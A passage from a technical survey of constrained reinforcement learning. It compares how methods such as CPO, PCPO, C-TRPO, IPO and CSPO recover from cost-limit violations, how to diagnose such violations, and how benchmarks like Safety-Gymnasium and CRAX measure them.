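PCPO has no separate recovery mode. Its reward step goes to (0.141, 0.141), where the predicted excess is 0.441, and the projection subtracts this excess from the first parameter. The result, (−0.3, 0.141), is predicted to meet the limit after one update and loses less reward than the CPO step.

But the step leaves the trust region, with a KL divergence of 0.055 instead of 0.02. The term $\delta + c^2/(2s)$ in the PCPO bounds for an infeasible policy is 0.065 here, which makes the worst-case violation 1.8 times as large as it would be with $\delta$ alone. At an excess of 3, the KL divergence would be 4.5, more than 200 times $\delta$, and the linear cost model would predict the policy's real cost poorly. An implementer can limit the problem by capping the KL divergence of the projection and spreading a large correction over several updates.

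### When C-TRPO returns to reward steps

When the policy breaks the limit, C-TRPO takes the same cost-only step as CPO, but it stays in recovery until the cost falls to 80% of the limit (20 for a limit of 25). Recovery restarts only if the cost exceeds the limit again. This gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, helps prevent rapid switching in and out of recovery, just as it keeps a thermostat from turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

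One reason for the gap is that cost estimates are noisy. If the standard error is 2, a policy with a true cost of 24.9 appears to break the limit of 25 in 48% of batches, so without the gap the algorithm would keep alternating between reward steps and recovery steps. A policy with a true cost of 20 appears to break the limit in fewer than 1% of batches. *Embedding Safety into RL* also notes that C-TRPO's divergence estimates tend to be more reliable for policies well inside the limit.

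If the threshold for leaving recovery is below 22 and no policy can reach a cost lower than 22, the algorithm never leaves recovery, even though feasible policies exist. This shows up as a long run of recovery steps in which the cost has stopped falling, and raising the threshold fixes it.

### Methods that need a feasible policy

IPO's objective is undefined when the slack is negative, so it needs a feasible starting policy. Interior-point solvers in other fields find a feasible start with a first phase that ignores the objective and reduces the violation until every limit has positive slack. IPO can do the same by taking steps that only reduce the cost before switching on the barrier. It is worth continuing these steps until the slack is several times the standard error of the cost estimate, because otherwise a noisy batch can make the slack negative again.

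A warm start is unnecessary if the untrained policy already meets the limit, as in the Point-Gather test with a limit of 1 bomb. It is also unnecessary if the method smooths the barrier, as CSAC-LB does.

Lyapunov methods fail for a different reason. An infeasible baseline makes the allowance negative, for example −0.05 per step, so the new policy has to lower the expected cost by at least that much in every state. In a state where cutting across a hazard adds a cost of 3, the robot can meet this condition by reducing the probability of doing so by 1.7 percentage points. On open floor, every action may have the same expected cost, in which case no policy can meet the condition.

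When the model is known, an agent can get back under the limit by choosing the action with the lowest expected future cost in every state, recomputing those costs for the new policy and repeating. The expected cost never rises from one round to the next, and the procedure can stop at the first policy that meets the limit.

### Correcting by the steepness of the cost

The penalty in CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization), which Belouadah and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, comes from the shortest parameter change that brings the linearised cost back to the limit,

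$$x = -\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}\,b, \qquad \|x\| = \frac{c}{\|b\|}.$$

This is the Euclidean projection of PCPO, applied to the current policy instead of the policy after a reward step.

Gradient estimates are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess. It adds to the Lagrangian loss the term

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,\max\big(0,\ c(\theta)\big)^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\|b\|^2+\varepsilon},$$

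where $c(\theta)$ is the predicted excess of the new policy and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The gradient of this term is the cost gradient times $\alpha w c$, so the weight on cost rises from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \alpha w c$ as soon as the policy breaks the limit. The algorithm computes $w$ once per update, at the price of one extra gradient, and smooths it over time.

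The next table shows the effect of this term alone for $c = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.85$ and a gradient step of size 1. The last column shows the result for an ordinary squared penalty, with $w = 1$ everywhere.

| Size of the cost gradient | Weight added to cost | Length of the change | Predicted fall in cost | Predicted fall with $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (flat) | 25.5 | 2.55 | 0.255 | 0.003 |
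| 1 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 10 (steep) | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.255 | 25.5 |

The ordinary penalty hardly corrects the policy on the flat surface and overshoots by a factor of 85 on the steep one. CSPO removes the same share of the excess in all three cases.

The reward gradient can still outweigh the correction. In the two-parameter example, a gradient step of size 1 on the reward raises the cost by 1, while the correction lowers it by only 0.255. With the multiplier at zero, the cost therefore keeps rising until it exceeds the limit by $1/0.85 \approx 1.2$. Belouadah and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the threshold is proportional to $1/\alpha$. CSPO relies on the multiplier to correct smaller violations, so it shortens the lag of Lagrangian methods but doesn't remove it.

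Once the policy is feasible, CSPO's extra term and its gradient are both zero. The method therefore has the same first-order optimality conditions as the original problem, unlike a barrier method with a fixed $t$.

Belouadah and colleagues advise a large $\alpha$ for tasks where violations are sudden, such as running, and a small one where they build up gradually. They also propose an automatic rule that sets $\alpha$ to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1. At a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives $\alpha = 0.2$, and a cost of 50 or more gives $\alpha = 1$.

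To see how steepness affects recovery, they sorted the policies that broke the limit by the size of the cost gradient and compared the flattest 30% with the steepest 30%. The table gives the average number of training epochs each group took to get back under the limit.

| Task | Flat regions | Steep regions |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 |
| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 |

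Recovery took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in steep regions, and the policies kept about 99% of their reward or more in every case. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to more cautious steps there. The correction alone doesn't explain the difference, because it removes the same predicted share of the excess everywhere. The reward gradient is another likely cause, since the same reward step raises the cost more where the cost surface is steep. The breakdown covers only CSPO, so it doesn't show whether a plain Lagrangian method would have recovered more slowly in those regions.

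Noise also weakens the correction, because the squared size of an estimated gradient is on average the true squared size plus the variance of the noise. If the true squared size is 1 and the variance is 3, $w$ is about a quarter of what it should be.

### Starting from an unconstrained policy

A designer with a simulator could first train a policy for reward alone and then teach it to respect the limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks, with a limit of 25. They trained PPO on reward alone for half of the allowed steps, then used its parameters to initialise several constrained methods for the other half. They also tried a curriculum that spent a third of the steps on each of the easy, medium and hard levels in turn.

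The table orders the tasks by the cost of a PPO policy that trained without a limit for all 500 million steps.

| Task | Cost without a limit | Start from the unconstrained policy | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (reach goals among hazards) | 193 | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach (move an arm past hazards) | 106 | Every method but one broke the limit | More reward for all methods but one |
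| Humanoid Height (move under a low ceiling) | 54 | No gain | Gain |
| Walker Pathway (step between hazards) | 37 | Gain | Gain |

On Reacher Reach, the exception after the unconstrained start was FOCOPS, a first-order trust-region method that works out the best action probabilities near the current policy and then trains the network to match them. The curriculum helped every method except the Lagrangian method with the three-term multiplier of Stooke and colleagues.

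Starting from the unconstrained PPO policy helped only on the task where PPO was closest to the limit. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the scores suggest why. On Walker Pathway, PPO earned 11,025 at a cost of 37, while Lagrangian PPO trained directly under the limit earned 2,076 at a cost of 15. The direct methods were too conservative, and a much better policy was only slightly over the limit. On Point Goal, PPO earned 25.7, less than half of the 56.0 that P3O earned within the limit, so its policy was a poor starting point.

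Unconstrained PPO has no cost critic, so a constrained method that starts from a PPO policy must learn one from scratch. Its first updates therefore rely on poor cost estimates. Training the critic on a few batches before changing the policy should help.

### Choosing a start

The untrained policy may already be within the cost limit, so it's worth measuring its cost before choosing a warm start. Later policies may still exceed the limit, as the ant's did when its cost spiked in the circle task.

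**Pretraining for low cost** suits methods that need positive slack, such as IPO. Pretraining should end once the slack is comfortable, because a robot that minimises cost for too long may learn to stand still. Standing still satisfies the constraint, but if the policy has also become nearly deterministic, it explores too little to find any reward.

**Loosening the limit and then tightening it** keeps the reward in the objective during recovery. In the two-parameter example, a temporary limit could start 0.1 below the current cost and fall by 0.1 at each update. CPO would then take the step (−0.1, 0.173) three times. The table compares this with applying the final limit from the start, assuming the gradients don't change.

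| Method | Reward change after three updates | Excess of the three new policies |
|---|---|---|
| CPO with a falling limit | +0.22 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| PCPO | +0.12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| CPO with the final limit | +0.07 | 0.1, 0, 0 |

The falling limit gives the most reward and the most violation, so it suits training in a simulator. Each reduction has to be small enough for one update to achieve, or CPO goes back to cost-only steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained Lagrangian PPO at fixed limits of 15, 25 and 35, but didn't test a falling limit. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. The last reductions in a falling schedule are therefore likely to lose the most reward, and may need to be smaller.

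**A known safe policy** is the best choice when training happens on real hardware, because both alternatives may exceed the limit before the policy becomes feasible. It could be an existing controller or a policy trained in simulation. Its measured cost should be far enough below the limit to allow for measurement error. With a limit of 25 and a standard error of 2, the measured cost should be at most 21.7 for 95% confidence that the true cost is under the limit. The cost of a policy trained in simulation has to be measured on the real robot, under supervision, because it may be higher there.

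## Finding why a policy breaks a limit that its update respected

An update can pass every check in the code and still produce a policy that breaks the limit. In *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), CPO's final policies exceeded the limit of 25 on six of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Those runs lasted only 1 to 3 million steps, so some of the policies may have needed more training. An excess that persists usually comes from an approximation that the code makes and the theory does not.

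| Cause | Sign in the logs | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units | Measured changes in cost are about 10, 100 or 1,000 times the predicted ones | Log the discounted and undiscounted cost of every episode | Put the cost, the limit and the cost gradient in one unit |
| Sampling noise | The cost jumps between batches even when the policy hardly changes | Freeze a policy and run it for several hundred episodes | Larger batches or a lower target |
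| Cost critic too low | Predictions stay below the costs that follow | Compare predictions with costs from the frozen policy | More critic training, a second critic or an extra charge near hazards |
| Linearisation | The line search shortens most steps | Recompute the surrogate after the full step | Smaller trust region |
| New states | The cost rises more than the surrogate predicted, and the other tests find nothing | Compare the states that the old and new policies visit | Smaller trust region |

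It makes sense to check the units first, because this needs no new data, and noise second, because it can hide everything else.

### Splitting one violation into its parts

Suppose a batch puts the old policy's cost at 22, the surrogate predicts 24 for the new policy, and the next batch measures 33. The prediction seems to be wrong by 9. In a simulator, the implementer can freeze both policies and run each for 900 episodes. If the old policy then costs 27 and the new one 30, the error of 9 has three parts:

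- The first batch underestimated the old policy's cost by 5.
- The second batch overestimated the new policy's cost by 3.
- The surrogate predicted a rise of 2 when the real rise was 3, an error of 1.

Most of this violation is noise. The remaining error of 1 may be noise too, because the difference between two averages of 900 episodes has a standard error of 1.4 if the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30.

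If a clear error in the predicted change remains, four estimates of that change help to locate it:

1. the linear model's prediction, $b^Tx$;
2. the surrogate, recomputed on the batch with the new policy;
3. the same surrogate, with cost advantages from long reruns instead of the critic;
4. the measured difference between the two frozen policies.

A gap between the first two estimates is linearisation error, one between the second and third is critic error, and one between the last two arises because the new policy visits different states.

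### Sampling noise

Suppose each update uses 20 episodes and the standard deviation is still 30. The standard error of the average is then $30/\sqrt{20} = 6.7$. A standard deviation of 30 is realistic. Liu and colleagues found standard deviations of 24 on PointGoal, 33 on Ant and 47 on PointButton when they tested policies from SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. These figures pool five training runs, so the standard deviation for a single policy is probably somewhat smaller.

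A policy with a true cost of exactly 25 looks feasible in slightly more than half of the batches, because an episode's cost can't fall below zero but can rise far above the average. If the costs follow a gamma distribution, a common model for such skewed data, the share is 54%. In the batches that look feasible, the apparent slack averages about 5, and CPO can use all of it to raise the reward.

For 95% confidence that the true cost is under 25, the measured cost should be at most $25 - 1.645 \times 6.7 = 14$. The table shows how this target changes with batch size, for episodes of 1,000 steps.

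| Episodes per update | Standard error | Highest measured cost for 95% confidence | Updates in 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 500 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 125 |
| 320 | 1.7 | 22.2 | 31 |
| 1,280 | 0.8 | 23.6 | 8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as much data per update. An algorithm could instead average the cost over the last four batches of 20 episodes, which gives the same standard error as a single batch of 80 without reducing the number of updates. But this average lags behind a rising cost, much as a learned Lagrange multiplier does.

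The confidence level also applies to one policy at a time. A policy with a true cost of 25 still passes the stricter test in 5% of batches, so a run of 500 updates can include several violations that the test misses.

### Discounted costs and undiscounted limits

In a 1,000-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 25 spread evenly over the steps has a discounted total of only 2.5. Predicted changes in cost differ by the same factor of 10. If an update raises the average cost advantage by 0.005 per step, the discounted cost rises by $0.005/(1-\gamma) = 0.5$, while the episode cost rises by about 5.

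As the section on CPO showed, FSRL and OmniSafe do not multiply the average cost advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$ or by the episode length. So before any scaling of the advantages, they predict a rise of 0.005 when the episode cost rises by 5.

Discounting gives late steps little weight, so a policy can also lower its discounted cost just by entering hazards later in the episode. FSRL avoids this by giving every step in the batch equal weight, although the theory weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

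Papers can also be unclear about whether costs are discounted. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the costs in its training curves as discounted but sets the limit at 25. A discounted limit of 25 would allow a robot to spend about 250 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, so the curves probably show undiscounted totals.

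Two checks detect a mismatch:

- **The ratio of undiscounted to discounted cost.** It should be about 10 for evenly spread costs with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps. If it rises during training, the policy is moving its costs to later steps.
- **A plot of measured against predicted changes in cost.** The points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. A slope near 10, 100 or 1,000 points to a missing factor.

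The simplest fix is to multiply the average cost advantage by the episode length, which puts the predictions in the same units as the benchmark's limit. This assumes that the change in cost is spread evenly over the episode. The alternative is to convert the limit to 2.5 and use discounted costs throughout.

### A cost critic that predicts too little

Gao, Ding and their co-authors, who also proposed EPO, argue that cost critics tend to underestimate cost. When a policy breaks its limit, the update moves it towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. For example, if ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of the ten predictions is about 8.5 on average.

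Q-learning trains the critic on the lowest prediction for the next state, and the error in that prediction spreads to earlier states. If each training target is 0.1 too low, the bias grows to $0.1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Gao and colleagues tested for the bias by comparing critic predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics in both CPO and the three-term multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues underestimated the cost throughout training on several tasks.

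The explanation fits these two methods less well than the measurement does, because it covers Q-learning and deterministic policies. Both methods instead learn the value of each state under the current policy, without taking a minimum over actions. A critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising would also predict too little cost. If giving the critic more training steps per update shrinks the bias, lag is at least part of the cause.

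Their remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), adds a charge in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones:

1. Store the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost.
2. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states, using a compressed description of the state.
3. Compute the extra cost $c^I = \sqrt{\sum_i \xi/(l_i^2+\xi)}$, where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour and $\xi = 0.001$.
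4. Train the critic on the real cost plus $\beta c^I$, where $\beta$ is an adjustable weight.

If all ten neighbours are at distance 0, the extra cost is 3.2 before normalisation. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.10 at a distance of 1, so it is concentrated around known hazards.

The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic's predictions are below the sampled costs and falls when they are above. The formula for $\beta$ at the $n$-th update also contains the factor $\gamma^n$, which is about 0.007 by the 500th update when $\gamma = 0.99$. This factor is needed for the convergence proof, but it makes the correction fade even if the bias persists.

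Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks, with six seeds and 10 million steps each. It broke the limit less than the methods it was built on, at similar reward, and on the running tasks it stayed under the limit throughout training. They also tried two simpler remedies:

- **Two critics.** Training two cost critics and using the higher prediction reduced the bias but did not remove it.
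- **A constant extra charge.** Charges of 3, 5 and 15 lowered the reward, and a charge of 5 led to more frequent violations than a charge of 3. A constant hardly changes the cost advantages, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

Critic errors matter at least as much for off-policy methods, which learn from data that earlier policies collected. One such method, SGPC, uses the critic to decide which actions need correcting. When the predicted cost of an action is above the limit, SGPC tries 16 to 64 small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards the best one. An offset in the critic therefore changes the true cost at which correction starts.

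To reduce the offset, Liu and colleagues subtract the critic's average prediction from the average discounted cost of recent episodes and add the difference to every prediction. If the critic averages 1.5 and the episodes cost 2.5, every prediction rises by 1.0. They describe this as a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different numbers of remaining steps. For example, if every step costs 0.025 and the discounted cost of an episode is 2.5, a perfect critic that accounts for the end of the episode averages 2.25 over all steps. The method would then add 0.25 to predictions that were already correct.

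A single correction also can't fix a critic whose estimates are too low near hazards and too high elsewhere. The SGPC experiments don't show how much the correction helps, because no ablation removes only the correction.

### Linearisation and large networks

For a small parameter change $x$, the linear model predicts a change in cost proportional to the length of $x$. Belouadah and colleagues give the standard bound on its error, which is $\tfrac{L}{2}\|x\|^2$ if the cost gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted change but quarters the error bound.

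The policy that cuts across a hazard with probability 0.01 shows the effect. Its parameter is the log-odds of cutting across, and the expected cost in that state is proportional to this probability.

| Rise in log-odds | Probability in the linear model | Actual probability | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 1.28% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.50% | 1.64% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.99% | 2.67% | 0.68 |
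| 2 | 2.98% | 6.95% | 3.97 |

Each doubling of the step multiplies the error by four to six. At the largest step, which is about the size that the quadratic model of the KL divergence allows at $\delta = 0.02$, the probability rises three times as much as the linear model predicts.

CPO's line search catches this kind of error, but PCPO has no line search, so the error carries over into the new policy. If most of the steps that CPO's line search accepts are less than half the full length, the linear and quadratic models are poor approximations at the current $\delta$.

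With a large network, an update can also keep the KL divergence under $\delta$ in the sampled states and still change the policy much more in states between them. A batch of 20 episodes has 20,000 states. For a robot with two controls, these states can constrain the update in only about 40,000 of the million directions available to a network with a million parameters. The line search can't detect this problem because it checks the step on the same batch used to compute it.

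To test for this, the implementer can leave two of the 20 episodes out of the update and measure the KL divergence on them afterwards. If it is well above the divergence on the other 18, the update has fitted the batch too closely, and the implementer can use more data per update, a smaller $\delta$ or more damping.

### Safety margins and what they cost

A margin can absorb noise and moderate errors in the cost critic, but it can't correct a mismatch of units. If the code underestimates increases in cost by a factor of 1,000, a single update can still far overshoot the limit, even if the limit is lowered from 25 to 14.

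**A lower limit** is the simplest margin. The Lagrange multiplier approximates how much reward is lost for each unit of cost by which the limit is lowered. With a multiplier of 0.1, aiming for 14 instead of 25 would lose about 1.1 units of reward, or more if the multiplier rises as the limit tightens.

The next table shows the reward of SGPC, built on SAC, at three limits.

| Task | Limit 25 | Limit 15 | Limit 5 |
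|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,886 | 2,760 | 2,829 |
| Hopper | 1,121 | 1,138 | 1,046 |
| Walker2d | 2,831 | 2,790 | 2,601 |
| PointGoal | 25.6 | 19.4 | 18.7 |

On the running tasks, the reward fell by at most 8%. These figures probably understate the usual loss, because SGPC was already well under the limit of 25, with costs between 1.5 and 12.6. On PointGoal, the reward fell by about a quarter, but its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to about 10. Both changes could have happened because one of the five runs failed to learn the task, so the drop may not be a general effect of the tighter limit.

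In **cost shaping**, Achiam and colleagues add a term to the cost when they predict that the agent will enter an unsafe state, so the safety margin applies where the danger is. They predicted 5 steps ahead for the point mass in the circle task and 20 for the larger robots. The term had a weight of 1, except in Ant-Gather, where it was 0.01. They left it out of Point-Gather because its episodes last only 15 steps.

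The weight matters because the added cost applies on every step before an entry. Suppose the robot stays in a hazard for two steps on average, its entries are far apart, and the predictions are accurate. With a horizon of 20 steps and a weight $w$, each entry adds 2 to the true cost and about $20w$ to the shaped cost.

| Weight | Shaped cost per entry | True cost when the shaped cost is 25 |
|---|---|---|
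| 1 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 22.7 |

In this example, a weight of 1 would make the real limit about a tenth of the stated one. An implementer should log both the true cost and the shaped cost, and lower the weight if the true cost is much further below the limit than needed to allow for noise.

**Smaller steps** reduce the errors from linearisation and from new states. Dividing $\delta$ by four halves the step length, so covering the same distance takes two updates and twice as much data. Each update has about a quarter of the original error, and the algorithm measures the cost again between the two. Smaller steps don't make the cost estimates less noisy, so if noise is the main cause of the violations, the extra data is better used for larger batches.

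## Measuring violations during training and comparing methods

A table of final costs doesn't show how the agent behaved during training. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO needed about 1.5 million of its 5 million training steps to meet its limit on Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, so the robot was over the limit for roughly the first 30% of training. The paper was comparing CPO with its own method, but the same problem arises with any method that starts with an unsafe policy.

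### Four measures of violation

The two invented runs below have a cost limit of 25 and finish at the same cost. An epoch is one round of data collection and updating.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in run A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Cost in run B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 24 |

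Tomilin and colleagues introduced the first of the following measures for CRAX, and Belouadah and colleagues introduced the other three for CSPO.

- **Cumulative violation** is the average excess over the limit during training, divided by the limit:
$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt,$$
where $\hat C(t)$ is the measured episode cost after $t$ steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Run A has an average excess of 7.5 and scores 0.30, while run B scores 0.05.
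- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs over the limit, counted after the first 30% of training. It is 2 out of 7 epochs (29%) for run A and 6 out of 7 (86%) for run B.
- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back under the limit. It is 2 for run A and 6 for run B.
- **Reward preservation** is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. If the reward in run A falls from 20 to 18 while the policy recovers, the score is 0.9.

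Run A is worse on cumulative violation, while run B is worse on frequency and time to safety. Run A does more damage if each unit of cost is a collision, but run B loses more working time if an inspector stops the robot whenever its policy is over the limit.

An older measure is the cost rate, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes as the sum of all costs divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes, the cost rate is 0.030 for run A and 0.025 for run B. Run B's rate equals the limit to three decimal places, so the run looks acceptable, but only because its safe epochs offset the unsafe ones. Safe epochs can't offset unsafe ones in cumulative violation because an epoch under the limit counts as zero.

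Each of the newer measures has limitations too. Violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training, so it would have missed nearly all of the 1.5 million unsafe steps in the CPO example. Time to safety is undefined for a violation that never ends. It also doesn't measure how often violations start, as the results for CSPO show.

| Method | PointGoal: epochs over the limit | PointGoal: time to safety | Ant: epochs over the limit | Ant: time to safety |
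|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 66 | 3.1 | 123 | 5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 112 | 7.1 | 122 | 14.0 |
| APPO | 116 | 4.1 | 139 | 4.6 |
| PPO with the three-term (PID) multiplier | 144 | 6.5 | 135 | 8.9 |
| FOCOPS | 215 | 21.5 | 150 | 24.0 |

APPO is a Lagrangian version of PPO with an added quadratic penalty. Belouadah and colleagues call the counts "number of violations", but they must be counts of epochs. On PointGoal, 112 separate PPO-Lagrangian violations lasting 7.1 epochs each would take about 790 epochs, but the run has only 500.

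On Ant, CSPO recovers from violations almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but spends the same number of epochs over the limit. Dividing the epochs over the limit by the recovery time suggests about 24 short violations for CSPO and 9 long ones for PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal, CSPO recovers faster and spends fewer epochs over the limit.

The methods differ less in reward preservation, with every score on these two tasks between 0.98 and 1.03. FOCOPS had the highest score of the five on Ant, probably because its recoveries took 24 epochs and the policy kept learning during them.

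The published recovery figures cover only Lagrangian and related first-order methods, not CPO, PCPO, IPO, P3O or C-TRPO. The main evidence on how the trust-region methods behave during training is therefore still the total excess figures given earlier for C-TRPO, CPO and P3O.

### What noise does to these measures

An epoch in the CSPO experiments has 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes on PointGoal. By the previous section's estimate for batches of this size, a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 appears to break it in about 46% of epochs. Noise alone gives this policy a cumulative violation of about 0.11. A method that settles at the limit therefore scores worse than one that settles at 18, even though neither policy truly exceeds it. Rerunning frozen copies of the policy, as in the previous section, separates noise from real violations.

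All of these measures also start from an average over episodes, which can hide individual episodes that exceed the limit. If the episode costs of that same policy follow a gamma distribution, about a third of its episodes have a cost above 25. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to limits on expected cost. For a benchmark, reporting the share of episodes over the limit next to the average is enough.

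*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread more fully with a violation-depth profile, which gives, for every level $b$, the expected discounted time during which a run's accumulated cost is at least $b$. Multiplying the area under this curve by $1-\gamma$ gives the expected discounted cost. Two policies can have the same area but different curves. If one policy always costs 25 and another costs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise, only the second has a profile above zero at $b = 100$.

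### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, was the field's first shared set of tasks. Simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and a cost signal separate from the reward records violations. Ray and colleagues ran several algorithms on the tasks to set baselines for later work.

Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, from Ji and colleagues, keeps the navigation tasks and adds more robots, more algorithms and speed-limited running tasks such as Ant and Humanoid. The *OmniSafe* (2023) library supplies modular algorithms that work with popular environments and can spread training over several processes. Belouadah and colleagues ran all their comparisons in it.

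In the 2019 Safety Gym baselines, TRPO and PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier did as well as CPO or better, even though CPO was designed to keep within the constraint limit and its lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. This damaged CPO's reputation, and Belouadah and colleagues cite the result as a motivation for the first-order Lagrangian methods that followed.

One explanation is the approximation errors in the CPO update. A learned multiplier is slower, but it keeps adjusting to the measured cost, so it can eventually correct for these errors.

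Another explanation is that the code differs. Ji and colleagues ran the same algorithms in several codebases and compared the ratio of average reward to average cost, where higher is better.

| Codebase | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO, by Ji and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Safety Starter Agents, OpenAI's code for Safety Gym | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.46 | – |

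CPO is far behind both Lagrangian methods in OpenAI's code but ahead of TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO. Ji and colleagues had a reason to make their own library look good, and the ratio favors methods that keep cost far below the limit, which the constraint doesn't require. Even so, CPO's score varies by a factor of three between codebases, while TRPO-Lagrangian's varies by only about 1.3. CPO is harder to implement, so a comparison in a single codebase is weaker evidence about it than about simpler methods.

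### The CSPO comparison

The earlier Safety-Gymnasium figures for IPO and PCPO come from the CSPO paper, in which Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks. They used 10 million steps per run, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average reward and cost of ten of these methods at the end of training, for a navigation task and a running task.

| Method | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost | Humanoid reward | Humanoid cost |
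|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| IPO | 23.4 | 27.5 | 6,270 | 30.4 |
| APPO | 23.1 | 24.3 | 6,093 | 25.3 |
| CPO | 22.6 | 26.9 | 6,213 | 18.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 | 22.0 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| EPO | 20.2 | 24.6 | 5,746 | 13.1 |
| PCPO | 19.8 | 27.1 | 4,706 | 14.7 |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 | 24.8 | 5,451 | 15.9 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 | 30.8 | 5,296 | 26.7 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 6.4 | 25.1 | 6,417 | 26.4 |

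The three second-order methods, CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, were well below the cost limit on Humanoid. On PointGoal, CPO and PCPO exceeded it by about 2, and C-TRPO just met it. This fits the earlier explanation that costs are harder to predict in navigation. The cost on Humanoid depends on the robot's speed, whereas on PointGoal it depends on hazards the robot meets only occasionally.

The PID multiplier is among the best methods for reward on Humanoid and the worst on PointGoal, so an average over both tasks would not reflect its performance on either one.

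CSPO has the highest reward in both columns, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced it. That paper chose CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and running tasks, while P3O and IPO used the same penalty factor on every task. The lead is also small. On PointGoal, CSPO's reward was 23.8 ± 0.75 and APPO's was 23.1 ± 0.35, so their 95% intervals overlap. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, less than FOCOPS (2,871) and C-TRPO (2,749), which both stayed within the limit.

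The numbers for CPO carry a further doubt because of the problems in the OmniSafe code described earlier.

### CRAX: more tasks, steps and seeds

CRAX runs the physics simulation on a graphics processor and, at its peak, is 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. They used the extra speed to train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

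A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among the methods with a cost below 25. With eight tasks and three levels, there are 24 wins in total. The last column shows the wins recalculated from the published scores, counting any cost up to 26 as safe.

| Method | Wins | Share of tasks where it was safe | Wins if 26 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 |
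| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| PPO without a limit | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 |

Moving the cost threshold by 1 eliminates the gap between FOCOPS and CRPO. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, but it ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, because its cost was just over the threshold. Each final policy ran for 128 test episodes. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 30 per episode, the standard error of the average cost would be about 0.8, several times the difference in cost that decided the ranking.

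A method can also win a comparison while earning almost no reward. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot may put only its two centre feet on the floor, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6.

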